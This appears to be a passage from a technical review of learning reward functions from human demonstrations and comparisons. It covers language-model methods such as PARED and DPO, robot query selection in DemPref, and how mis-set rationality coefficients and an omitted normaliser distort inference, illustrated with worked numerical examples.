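The final weights aren't probabilities, and the scheme with the most weight needn't be the true one. Joshi and colleagues describe the method as hedging between rewards, and distinguish it from copying the demonstrator or recovering her reward function. In an extreme case, a learner that knows every answer is correct can answer perfectly without any data, but it can't learn from any number of demonstrations which answers a particular person would give to new questions.

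To learn from a fixed dataset, the algorithm goes through the demonstrations once and saves its policy at each step. It then answers each new question with a saved policy chosen at random. A version for demonstrators who sometimes give worse answers lowers weights gradually instead of setting them to zero.

### What one correct answer cannot settle

The weighted vote isn't yet practical for language models because a direct implementation needs a weight for every possible reward function. Even a reward model with a single 32-bit parameter would have more than four billion versions, and each additional parameter multiplies that number by the same factor. The logarithm keeps the number of mistakes manageable, but it doesn't reduce the number of weights.

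A large class can also make the guarantee useless. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with three possible answers. All but one of the marking schemes accept answer 1 for every question, along with either 2 or 3, and they differ in which of the two they accept for each question. The remaining scheme always accepts 2 and 3 but never accepts 1.

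If the demonstrator never gives answer 1, the learner can't tell whether 1 is always correct or never correct. If it answers 1 to new questions, it may be wrong every time. If it answers 2 or 3, it may pick the wrong one, since earlier questions don't show which is correct for a new question. With 1,000 questions, there are $2^{1000} + 1$ schemes, so the weighted vote guarantees only that the learner will make at most about 1,000 mistakes.

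Someone could resolve this by telling the learner whether answer 1 is correct for a single question. If it is, the learner can always answer 1; otherwise it can always answer 2. Hanneke and colleagues prove more generally that learning from demonstrations can be much harder than learning from right-or-wrong feedback or complete lists of correct answers. When questions have up to three correct answers, reducing the error rate tenfold can take about 1,000 times as many demonstrations, but only about ten times as many complete lists.

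Mistakes by the demonstrator create another difficulty, but letting the learner give more than one answer can help. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) gives an example with two answers, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer slightly more often, say 52% of the time. A learner limited to one answer needs thousands of demonstrations to work out which is more common, but this is unnecessary if it can give both. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's performance is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ with one answer and $1/\varepsilon$ with two or more. This only helps if a user or checker can recognise the better answer.

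### The model's own answers as the rejected options

Another approach is to choose explicitly which answers count as rejected. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a learner restricted to a fixed set of demonstrations can't explore behaviour outside it. But a language model can generate new answers at any time, which a learner can compare with the demonstrations.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses this idea in a method called PARED. The method describes each answer by eight features: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five measures of topic, and length. It trains a simple classifier on these features, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that it is a demonstration. Reinforcement learning trains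 the model to increase this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version. As the model changes, the method refits the classifier on recent answers.

PARED trains its classifier to label the model's own answers as not demonstrated, without measuring whether they are bad. Some may be as good as the demonstration. The small number of features limits the harm. In the sorting example, program B would score as highly as program A if the two had the same features, even though nobody demonstrated B. But so would broken program C, unless the fault lowered its helpfulness score.

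In the main experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. They compared this training with three alternatives. Fine-tuning used the demonstrations alone. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, treated each demonstration as preferred to one of the model's own answers. Direct reward training maximised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the trained model to the original.

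| Method | Without fine-tuning first | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | – | 79.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

DPO also treated the model's own answers as rejected but didn't improve the original model, so naming rejected answers wasn't enough by itself. PARED did improve it, but less than fine-tuning did. PARED helped most clearly after fine-tuning, which suggests that the demonstrations contained information the model had not learned by copying them. Its lead over DPO is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap slightly. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED reached 64.6% without fine-tuning and 65.5% after it, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone.

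The results also varied between models and datasets. On Gemma 3, PARED raised the fine-tuned model from 50.1% to 61.8%, but maximising the two scores directly reached 75.9%. On a different set of prompts with Qwen2.5, PARED did better without fine-tuning (71.7%) than after it (66.6%).

The set of rejected answers has to change as the model changes. When the researchers fitted the classifier only once, it rewarded longer answers. The fine-tuned model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated a typical model answer as more like a demonstration than the real demonstrations, but the win rate was only 58.1%. When the researchers refitted the classifier during training, the rejected group included the long answers, and average length stayed near 648 tokens.

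Removing length from the features worked almost as well. After fine-tuning, the win rate was 83.7% with a fixed classifier and 84.6% with a refitted one. Without fine-tuning first, the win rate with a refitted classifier was also 84.6%, compared with 72.1% when length was included. The designer's choice of features can therefore matter more than when the alternatives are updated.

Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment. A single AI model judged the answers, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's bias toward certain styles. The reported intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

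### Preference training after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model on demonstrations and then train it on comparisons between answers. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that the two stages learn the same kind of reward. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from it, the reward implied by the trained model $\pi$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

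$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + V(x).$$

$V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. Fine-tuning changes the implied reward in the average direction of the demonstrations, while DPO changes it in the direction that separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

Comparing answers can correct an error that remains after fine-tuning. In the sorting example, programs B and C each had probability 0.2 after training on A. Training on more copies of A would keep them tied, but training on a judgement that B is better than C would raise B's probability relative to C's, even though the programmer wrote neither. This helps only with the pairs that someone compares, or with similar pairs if the model generalises to them.

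Fine-tuning also affects how well the later preference training works. In Wang and colleagues' derivation, the term involving the original model becomes a constant in ordinary fine-tuning, so it does nothing to stop the model from drifting away from the original. They suggest compensating with a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, this raised Mistral's win rate after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%, and Llama 3's from 17.3% to 19.4%. But with SimPO, another preference method, Mistral's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

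Wang and colleagues also tried two fine-tuning objectives that keep the reference to the original model. On Mistral, these scored slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning at first (6.2% and 6.5%, against 6.7%) but higher after DPO (23.1% and 23.6%, against 21.5%). A model that has copied its demonstrations more successfully is therefore not always a better starting point for learning from comparisons. One possible reason is that gentler fine-tuning leaves more probability on good answers that nobody demonstrated, but these benchmarks can't confirm this because they measure only the quality of the answers a model gives.

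If both stages learn the same kind of reward, it should be possible to combine them instead of running one after the other. Wang and colleagues tried this, but their attempts failed.

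## A robot that watches first and asks afterwards

A beginner who spills the coffee when she steers a robot with a joystick can still say which of two robot movements she prefers. Her answer doesn't depend on her skill with the joystick, and because the robot showed her both movements, we also know which one she rejected. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration can carry much more.

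*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents DemPref, a method in which the robot uses a person's demonstrations to form a rough estimate of what she wants, then refines it by asking her to compare trajectories. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) changed how the robot picks its questions and added a rule for when to stop asking. Neural networks had already learned Atari games from demonstrations and comparisons, but they needed more data than people can easily provide by steering a physical arm.

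Comparisons can also reveal preferences that skilled demonstrators don't show. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

### Picking a question she can answer

DemPref assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of trajectory $\xi$ and the weight vector $w$ has length at most 1. The demonstrations give the robot its first belief about $w$, written $b^0$. After each answer, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using the Boltzmann model normalised over only the trajectories in the question. Demonstrations and answers can have different rationality coefficients.

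Palan and colleagues chose questions by volume removal, which favours questions whose answers the robot finds hardest to predict. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a question that compares two identical trajectories gets the best possible score under this rule, because the robot can't predict the answer, even though it won't learn anything from it.

They replace the rule with information gain:

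$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(q \mid Q, b) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid Q, w)\big].$$

Here $q$ is her answer to question $Q$, $b$ is the robot's current belief and $H$ is entropy in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights, which comes from her difficulty in choosing. A good question is one she can answer reliably but whose answer the robot can't predict.

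Suppose the robot thinks a passenger is equally likely to prefer fast or slow merging, and asks her to choose between a fast merge and a slow one. The table shows how the two rules score this question as the difference in reward between the options grows, with $\beta$ = 1.

| Difference in reward | Chance she picks the one she prefers | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
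| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.007 bits |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |

Volume removal gives the three questions the same score. If the robot's range of speeds runs from 20 to 30 mph, it might ask whether she would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1, because that divides the range in half. Information gain gives a higher score to a question with a wider gap between the speeds. That question is easier to answer and also more informative, because the robot learns little about what she wants from a near-random answer.

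"Easy" here means only that one option is much better than the other by her own standards. She may still have trouble seeing how the options differ. One participant in Palan and colleagues' study found it "tricky" to tell what the robot was asking about. Bıyık and colleagues also cite later research showing that easy questions can make people think the robot hasn't learned something it already knows.

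Another way to handle hard questions is to let people answer "about equal". In Bıyık and colleagues' version, someone shown two identical trajectories gives this answer 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. In simulation, this option reduced wrong answers under both rules. It helped volume removal most, because identical trajectories no longer got the best score.

### Why the demonstrations come first

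Bıyık and colleagues prove a theorem about the order of the two stages. If the robot chooses questions by information gain, collecting demonstrations first gives it at least as much information, on average, as collecting them last. The argument starts from an identity:

$$I(w; D, q) = I(w; D) + I(w; q \mid D).$$

$I(w; D, q)$ is the information that the demonstrations $D$ and the answers $q$ together give about $w$. For a fixed set of questions, this total is the same in either order, so order matters only because it affects which questions the robot asks. A robot that watches the demonstrations first can ask about whatever they left unclear, while one that asks first may ask about something the demonstrations would have shown anyway.

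For a single question, the result follows because the robot picks the question that maximises the last term. With several questions, the proof also needs the robot's sequence to be at least as good as the one it would have chosen without the demonstrations. But the robot picks questions one at a time, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this gives no guarantee about the sequence, so the proof has a gap for more than one question.

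The theorem also assumes that the person would give the same demonstrations in either order. But someone who has just watched the robot perform 15 pairs of movements might give a better demonstration than she would have at the start.

In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues compared giving the demonstration before the questions with giving it after them, on four tasks, using one demonstration, 15 questions and 100 random reward functions. Putting the demonstration first gave consistently but only slightly better results. They used only one demonstration because more would have made the difference even smaller. Leaving the demonstration out worsened results much more, especially in the first few questions.

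### When to stop asking

Each question takes the person's time and attention, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from its information gain. The robot stops asking when the result is negative for every question, and they prove that stopping is then optimal. This holds because answers overlap, so a question usually provides less new information after other questions than it would have at the start. If no single question's gain exceeds its cost now, the total gain from several won't exceed their total cost.

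This argument works when the list of questions is fixed in advance, but the robot can choose its next question after hearing an answer. Suppose a question gains 1 bit and carries a penalty of 1.05. Its answer shows which of two follow-up questions to ask, which raises the right follow-up's gain from 0.81 bits to 1. If the follow-up carries a penalty of 0.9, neither question is worth asking alone, so a robot using the stopping rule would ask neither. Yet asking both would gain 2 bits for a total penalty of 1.95.

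The rule still worked well in simulation. The researchers set the cost to favour questions whose options differed mainly in one feature, since these should be easier to interpret. After they tuned its overall level on 100 simulated users, the robot stopped asking close to the best point for 100 others on all four tasks. With real users, a designer would have to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth.

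### Trials in simulation and on the Fetch arm

Palan and colleagues simulated users with known weights to test how many questions a demonstration saves. They measured how closely the robot's belief matched the direction of the true weights. After one demonstration, the robot needed 10 questions to reach the accuracy that took 30 questions without one in a driving task, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching for a goal with a simulated Fetch arm.

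More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one for landing and, early on, for driving, but worse for the Fetch arm. The researchers attribute the Fetch result to lower-quality demonstrations, because that task is harder to demonstrate. Three poor demonstrations make the robot more confident in a belief that is further from the truth.

They also tried including the demonstration as an option in each question, alongside two new trajectories. The person ranks all three, and her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the landing task, ten of these questions worked as well as about 20 ordinary ones after a poor demonstration, and about 15 after a good one.

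The first study with real people had 15 participants, none of whom had used the system before. They taught a physical seven-joint Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant trained the arm twice, once using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions chosen by volume removal. The researchers chose these amounts because the two methods had similar accuracy with a simulated user. Participants then watched the arm perform the task in a new layout.

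Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred to use DemPref in future (p = 0.02 for both). They didn't find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, so it isn't surprising that five demonstrations taught the robot badly. The robot trained only on demonstrations often made no attempt to reach the goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the arm in one of the new layouts.

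The second study compared the two ways of choosing questions. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and about a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 answered questions about the physical Fetch arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with information gain, but the difference was significant only for driving and tossing. In those two tasks, participants preferred the trajectory learned through information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers didn't run this test on the Fetch arm because planning its movements would have taken too long.

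Neither study tested the complete method on people. The first tested demonstrations followed by the older kind of question, and the second tested the newer questions but not what a demonstration adds to them.

### The missing normaliser

Both papers give the same formula for the belief the robot forms from demonstrations:

$$b^0(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_{d \in D} \Phi(d)\Big)\, P(w).$$

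Like the posterior that Ramachandran and Amir printed, this leaves out the normaliser, even though the normaliser depends on $w$.

Suppose the reward depends on one feature, and the robot starts out thinking the person is equally likely to like it ($w$ = 1) or dislike it ($w$ = −1). Let $\beta_D$ = 5. The person's demonstration scores 0.2 on the feature, and the other feasible trajectories score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. She chose the lowest score available, so she probably dislikes the feature.

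| | She likes the feature | She dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator for her demonstration | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| Normaliser | 233.20 | 0.58 |
| Probability of her demonstration | 0.012 | 0.636 |
| Belief with the normaliser | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Belief without it | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Without the normaliser, the robot concludes from her positive score that she likes the feature. It would conclude this whatever else she could have done.

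Without the normaliser, the robot doesn't need to add up or sample the trajectories the person could have shown, which is difficult for an arm with seven joints. But choice-set misspecification is still possible, because omitting the normaliser replaces the list of alternatives with an arbitrary reference point. The right reference point in this example, as with the spilled coffee, is the midpoint of the range, but without the normaliser it is zero.

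Leaving out the normaliser makes the inference depend on how the designer describes the feature. When the beginner spilled 75% of her coffee, the robot that assumed the full range had a belief of 0.12 that she wanted none spilled. Without the normaliser, that belief falls to 0.0025. If the designer instead records the share of coffee she kept in the cup, 25%, the belief without the normaliser is 0.88. With the normaliser, both descriptions of the same spill give 0.12.

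Hoegerman and Losey work out when the normaliser is the same for every candidate reward function and so can safely be ignored. For weights of length 1, this happens when the features of the possible trajectories are spread evenly over a sphere centred at zero. They say that only a sphere works, but a solid ball would too, and real features rarely have either shape.

A designer can improve the estimate by centring each feature. In the example, subtracting 0.6 from every score puts the demonstration at −0.4, and the formula without the normaliser then gives the correct belief of 0.98. But the formula still exaggerates how strongly she feels. If we add a third hypothesis, that she doesn't care about the feature, the correct odds of dislike against indifference are 3.2 to 1, while the centred formula gives 7.4 to 1. Centring also requires the designer to know the range of scores the demonstrator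 could have achieved, so the designer still needs information about her choice set.

Bıyık and colleagues repeat the formula without the normaliser in their step-by-step algorithm. Hoegerman and Losey, one of whom co-wrote that paper, later list it among methods that ignore the normaliser. In their simulations, ignoring the normaliser gave the least accurate weights in all three tasks. Their recommended method took 20% longer on their cup example than approximating the normaliser by sampling or by its largest term.

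This problem may have affected DemPref's experiments less than the example suggests. Bıyık and colleagues mostly set $\beta_D$ to 0.02, which makes each demonstration weak evidence. With features on the scale of the example, the robot would assign a probability of only 0.502 to the mistaken belief that she likes the feature.

The omission might still help explain some of the results on the Fetch arm. The features in that task were the average distance from the goal, height above the table and distance from the block. If these were plain distances, every demonstration would increase all three weights, and three demonstrations would increase them more than one. The robot would learn to keep away from the block, but also from the goal. However, a single demonstration improved accuracy in the simulated Fetch task, which suggests that the scaling there was less harmful than this.

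Questions can correct the error, because the normaliser for each answer covers every option offered. In the one-feature example, the robot might ask the person to choose between trajectories that score 0.2 and 1. If she picks 0.2, and her answers are as reliable as her demonstrations, the robot's probability that she dislikes the feature rises from 0.12 to 0.88. However, after five identical demonstrations, a robot that leaves out the normaliser would be more than 99.99% sure that she likes the feature. It would then expect to learn less than 0.001 bits from any question, so even a small penalty for asking would stop it from asking any.

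The theorem about order doesn't rule this out, because its measure of information uses proper probabilities for the demonstrations. A robot that follows the printed formula chooses its questions using a different belief.

### What a full set of comparisons adds

Comparisons can also give information that perfect demonstrations with a correct normaliser can't. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study how a teacher who knows the reward function can best teach it to a learner. They use the constraint reading, in which each piece of feedback rules out some weights, and ask which weights remain after unlimited feedback of one kind.

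A demonstration shows which trajectory from a starting point is at least as good as all the others, but not how the others compare with each other. For example, a diner who values steak at 3, soup at 2 and salad at 1 will always order steak if she makes no mistakes. Her orders leave two of the six possible rankings of the dishes, because they don't show whether she prefers soup or salad. If the waiter can ask her about every pair, only the correct ranking remains, and he knows to offer her soup when the steak runs out.

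The proof generalises this example. Every constraint from a demonstration also follows from the answer to some comparison, so a complete set of comparisons rules out all the weights that demonstrations rule out. The set also includes comparisons between inferior trajectories, which can rule out more weights. Larian and colleagues conclude that comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible weights than demonstrations do.

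The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the teacher never makes a mistake, and that the learner sees every comparison in which one trajectory is truly better. It also assumes that at least one of those comparisons rules out weights that demonstrations allow. This last condition fails if the only feature is the amount of coffee spilled, because once an expert has shown that spilling nothing is best, the learner can infer that spilling 25% is better than spilling 75%.

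As written, the result also requires that no two optimal trajectories with different features tie. A diner who likes steak and lobster equally might order steak one night and lobster another. Under the constraint reading, her orders show that each is at least as good as the other, so the two must be equal. The proof compares only pairs with a clear winner, so it would miss this. Letting her answer "about equal" would solve the problem.

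The assumption of perfect demonstrations favours demonstrations, because the constraints from a beginner's attempts may be false.

However, a complete set of comparisons for the robot with 1,048,576 possible sequences of moves would contain about 550 billion pairs. Most would be redundant if the reward had only a few weights, but the proof doesn't establish how many are enough. Each comparison gives only one constraint, whereas a demonstration can give thousands.

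Larian and colleagues measured how much demonstrations and comparisons narrowed the range of possible weights in a small grid world with two features. One demonstration left only a narrow range, and further demonstrations changed it little. One comparison left a wide range, and after five comparisons the range was still clearly wider than after five demonstrations. After about 15 to 20 comparisons, it was similarly narrow.

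The choice of pairs also matters. In a set of mazes with lava, randomly chosen pairs of trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched, so many comparisons revealed nothing about the most important part of the reward. When the teacher instead chose both the mazes and the feedback to cover as many constraints as possible, the learner had almost no regret in new mazes, whether it learned from comparisons, which took an average of 7.5 mazes, or from demonstrations, which took 5.5. That teacher knew the true reward, whereas a robot using DemPref has to choose its questions based on what it has learned so far.

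## How far to trust each kind of evidence

The beginner needs only judgement to answer, not skill with the joystick, so a robot that learns from both her answers and her demonstrations, as in DemPref, should not assume they are equally reliable. Many systems nevertheless use a single rationality coefficient, often 1, for every kind of evidence. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this matters for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person sees the robot's planned path and chooses where to halt it.

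### Measuring reliability on a known goal

To estimate $\beta$, they first give the person a goal that the robot also knows, such as a number of points for each colour of tile. If $r'$ is this known reward and she chooses $c$ from the options $C$, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{\beta}\Big[\beta\, r'(c) - \log \sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r'(c')\big)\Big],$$

with the bracket summed over all her calibration choices. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best $\beta$ is the one at which the model's average reward equals hers. Suppose an experimenter tells a diner that steak is worth 3 points, soup 2 and salad 1. If her orders average 2.58 points, the estimate is 1, and if they average 2.85, it is 2. If she never makes a mistake, the estimate grows without limit, so a designer has to cap it.

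The simulations used 10 by 10 grids with tiles of four colours. The robot saw 20 calibration responses of each type, then learned an unknown reward from five more. Its estimates of $\beta$ were off by about 0.05 on average. With very noisy feedback, the estimated $\beta$ led to much better behaviour than the default of 1, and did about as well as the true value.

### Too high or too low

Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. A meat-lover with $\beta$ = 1 orders soup about a quarter of the time. After one such order, a robot that assumes $\beta$ = 5 assigns a 99% probability to her avoiding meat, while one that assumes 0.5 assigns 62%. More generally, Ghosal and colleagues prove that if someone's choice is worse than her best option by some gap, the probability of that choice under her true reward is at most $\exp(-\hat\beta \times \text{gap})$, where $\hat\beta$ is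 the assumed $\beta$.

Setting the coefficient $\beta$ too low mainly slows learning. If another diner really avoids meat and chooses reliably, a robot that assumes $\beta = 1$ must see five soup orders to reach the confidence that a robot assuming $\beta = 5$ reaches after one.

Ghosal and colleagues also claim that if the person never makes mistakes, her true reward is among the best explanations of her choice whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes. Their proof leaves out the normaliser, and the claim is false. Suppose a perfect diner values soup at 2, salad at 1 and steak at 0, and orders soup. With $\beta$ = 1, her true values give that order a probability of 0.665, but values of 2, 0 and 0 give it 0.787. The practical advice to underestimate $\beta$ rather than overestimate it may still be sound, since both sets of values lead the robot to serve soup. In the simulations, too low a $\beta$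 made the learned weights less accurate but hardly affected behaviour.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar asymmetry with a different method, which infers a probability distribution over the long-run value of each action and derives the rewards from it. They simulated experts at four levels of reliability, from nearly random to nearly perfect, and trained the learner on each expert with each of the four values of $\beta$. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how much the learner's probability of taking the best action differed from the expert's.

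With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was less reliable than it really was. The effect of a wrong value for $\beta$, the expert's reliability, depended on the amount of data, but overall a slight underestimate was safer than an overestimate. These experts all followed the Boltzmann rule, so the tests don't cover systematic errors. Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner the true $\beta$ in their main experiments and left estimating it from the demonstrations to future work.

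### Fitting one number to a biased person

Ghosal and colleagues did test patterned errors, using three simulated biases:

- a short-sighted person gives too little weight to later rewards;
- an "extremal" person focuses on the most intense moment of a path and neglects the rest;
- an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a pessimist underestimates it.

No value of $\beta$ describes these people exactly. Fitting $\beta$ still improved learning from demonstrations by the short-sighted and extremal people, though often by much less than fully modelling the bias. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than acting at random, average regret for a person with both biases was 0.37 with $\beta$ = 1, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 with the correct model of her biases.

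Fitting $\beta$ didn't help with optimism because the best value varied widely from one reward function to another, so a value measured on one goal was a poor guide to the next. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model could describe the behaviour well using almost any reward function, so the robot couldn't tell which was right.

### Seven people on a slippery grid

In the user study, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard. The game ran at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the player didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each path were on each colour.

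For each reward function, the robot estimated $\beta$ from the same person's responses to the other four. Using this estimate instead of a default of 1 improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

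The p-values are probably too low, because the 35 trials came from only seven people. Calibration used four times as much feedback as the robot then used to learn each reward. That could be worthwhile if one calibration served many later tasks, but calibration requires people to pursue an assigned goal as reliably as their own.

### When a comparison teaches more

Ghosal and colleagues found that a demonstration was more informative than an equally reliable comparison at high values of $\beta$, but less informative at low values.

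Suppose, for example, that a diner's favourite dish is equally likely to be any of four on a menu of 20. Her favourite is worth 1 to her and every other dish is worth 0. The waiter can let her order from the whole menu or ask her to choose between two of the four.

| $\beta$ | Information from an order | Information from the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 2 | 0.27 bits | 0.24 bits |
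| 5 | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

When $\beta$ is 1, she orders one of the other 16 dishes about three-quarters of the time, which gives no information about her favourite. The question leaves those dishes out. When $\beta$ is 5, she usually orders her favourite, but the question may be about two dishes she doesn't much want. In a similar example by Ghosal and colleagues, the better kind of evidence changes near $\beta$ = 1. They also show that if the robot only needs to answer one either-or question about the reward, a well-chosen comparison can be better at every $\beta$.

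In an earlier experiment, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were best later, which is the order DemPref uses. But they treated both kinds of feedback as free of error, so their result applies to people who give reliable feedback. For a beginner, it may be better to start with comparisons.

A wrong $\beta$ can lead the robot to request the wrong feedback as well as misread it. In one simulation, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, but the robot assumed 1 for all three. Using the right values to choose what to ask for was particularly important because the robot's assumption made it undervalue comparisons. In another simulation, the robot assumed 10 when the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and using the right values to interpret the feedback mattered more. The advice to underestimate $\beta$ when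 unsure is therefore less safe when the robot chooses its own questions.

### A scale factor for one source

Demonstrations reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, a robot that assumes $\hat\beta$ when the true value is $\beta$ will therefore, given enough data, learn

$$\hat w = \frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\, w.$$

If the robot assumes $\hat\beta = 4$ and the true $\beta$ is 1, its weights are a quarter of their proper size but in the right proportions, so the best trajectory is the same. The error matters when something else fixes the scale, such as a prior or the requirement in Ghosal and colleagues' grids that the weights have length 1. It also matters if the objective includes a bonus for acting randomly, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. That paper's bound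 on the resulting loss is proportional to $(\beta/\hat\beta - 1)^2$, so doubling a small mismatch quadruples the bound.

Comparisons have the same ambiguity unless the options include something of known value. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) attaches a payment to each option. An extra unit of money changes the log-odds of choosing an option by exactly $\beta$, so people's responses to the payments reveal $\beta$.

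When a robot learns from both sources, it multiplies their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues give each source its own coefficient in this product:

$$P(d, q \mid w) = P(d \mid \beta_D w)\; P(q \mid \beta_C w),$$

where $d$ is a demonstration, $q$ is an answer to a comparison, and $\beta_D$ and $\beta_C$ are their coefficients. Multiplying both coefficients by the same number can still be offset by shrinking $w$, but changing their ratio can't. If both models are right, enough data can even reveal the ratio, because the two sources give weights that point in the same direction but differ in length. If the weights point in different directions, no pair of positive coefficients can reconcile them.

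### The spill against the answer

Suppose the robot sees the beginner spill 75% of the coffee. As before, it assumes that she could have spilled any amount and that she wants either none or all of it spilled. It then shows her two movements, one that spills nothing and one that spills 25%, and she chooses the one that spills nothing.

Her demonstration lowers the log-odds of "none" by $0.5\,\beta_D$, and her answer raises them by $0.25\,\beta_C$. The robot therefore reaches the right conclusion only if $\beta_C$ is more than twice $\beta_D$.

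| $\beta_D$ | $\beta_C$ | Ratio $\beta_C/\beta_D$ | Belief in "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.88 |

With a shared coefficient, the robot concludes that she wants the coffee spilled, despite her clear answer. The last two rows have the same ratio and lead to the same conclusion, but larger coefficients make the robot more confident. Under the constraint reading that Larian and colleagues use, two contradictory pieces of feedback would rule out every reward function.

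### The same spill every time

Calibration would only partly help this beginner. Suppose the experimenter asks her to keep all the coffee in the cup in half the trials and pour it all out in the other half. She spills 75% when she tries to spill none, and 100% when she tries to spill it all. With the wrong set of options, the fitted $\beta_D$ is about 1. After one spill of 75%, the robot's belief in "none" is then 0.38, compared with 0.12 when $\beta_D$ was 4. The robot is less sure, but it still favours the wrong hypothesis.

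(If she practised only keeping the coffee in the cup, the fit would be about −2.3, because she does worse than random. The robot would then interpret her 75% spill correctly, but if she deliberately poured everything out, it would conclude that she wanted none spilled.)

Lowering $\beta_D$ treats her shortfall as random, but she makes the same error every time. With $\beta_D$ = 1 and $\beta_C$ = 4, her one answer outweighs one demonstration and exactly balances two. After five demonstrations, the belief in "none" falls to 0.18. A smaller positive $\beta_D$ only delays this fall, and setting it to zero ignores her demonstrations.

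More answers would help, but comparisons can also have repeated errors. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person with limited attention who partly relies on a default choice. The default adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and $\beta$ doesn't scale it. In the example, the beginner's preference contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the log-odds, so a default of more than 1 towards the second movement she sees outweighs it. When $\beta$ is zero, her answer reflects only the default.

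A robot can do better if it has some way to tell which feedback is wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language model to estimate how likely each human judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, then gives each judgement its own coefficient between 0 and 1. In tests with three biased judgements for every sound one, this made the trained model less likely to prefer biased answers. This worked because the data still contained sound judgements to learn from, whereas the beginner's demonstrations all have the same fault.

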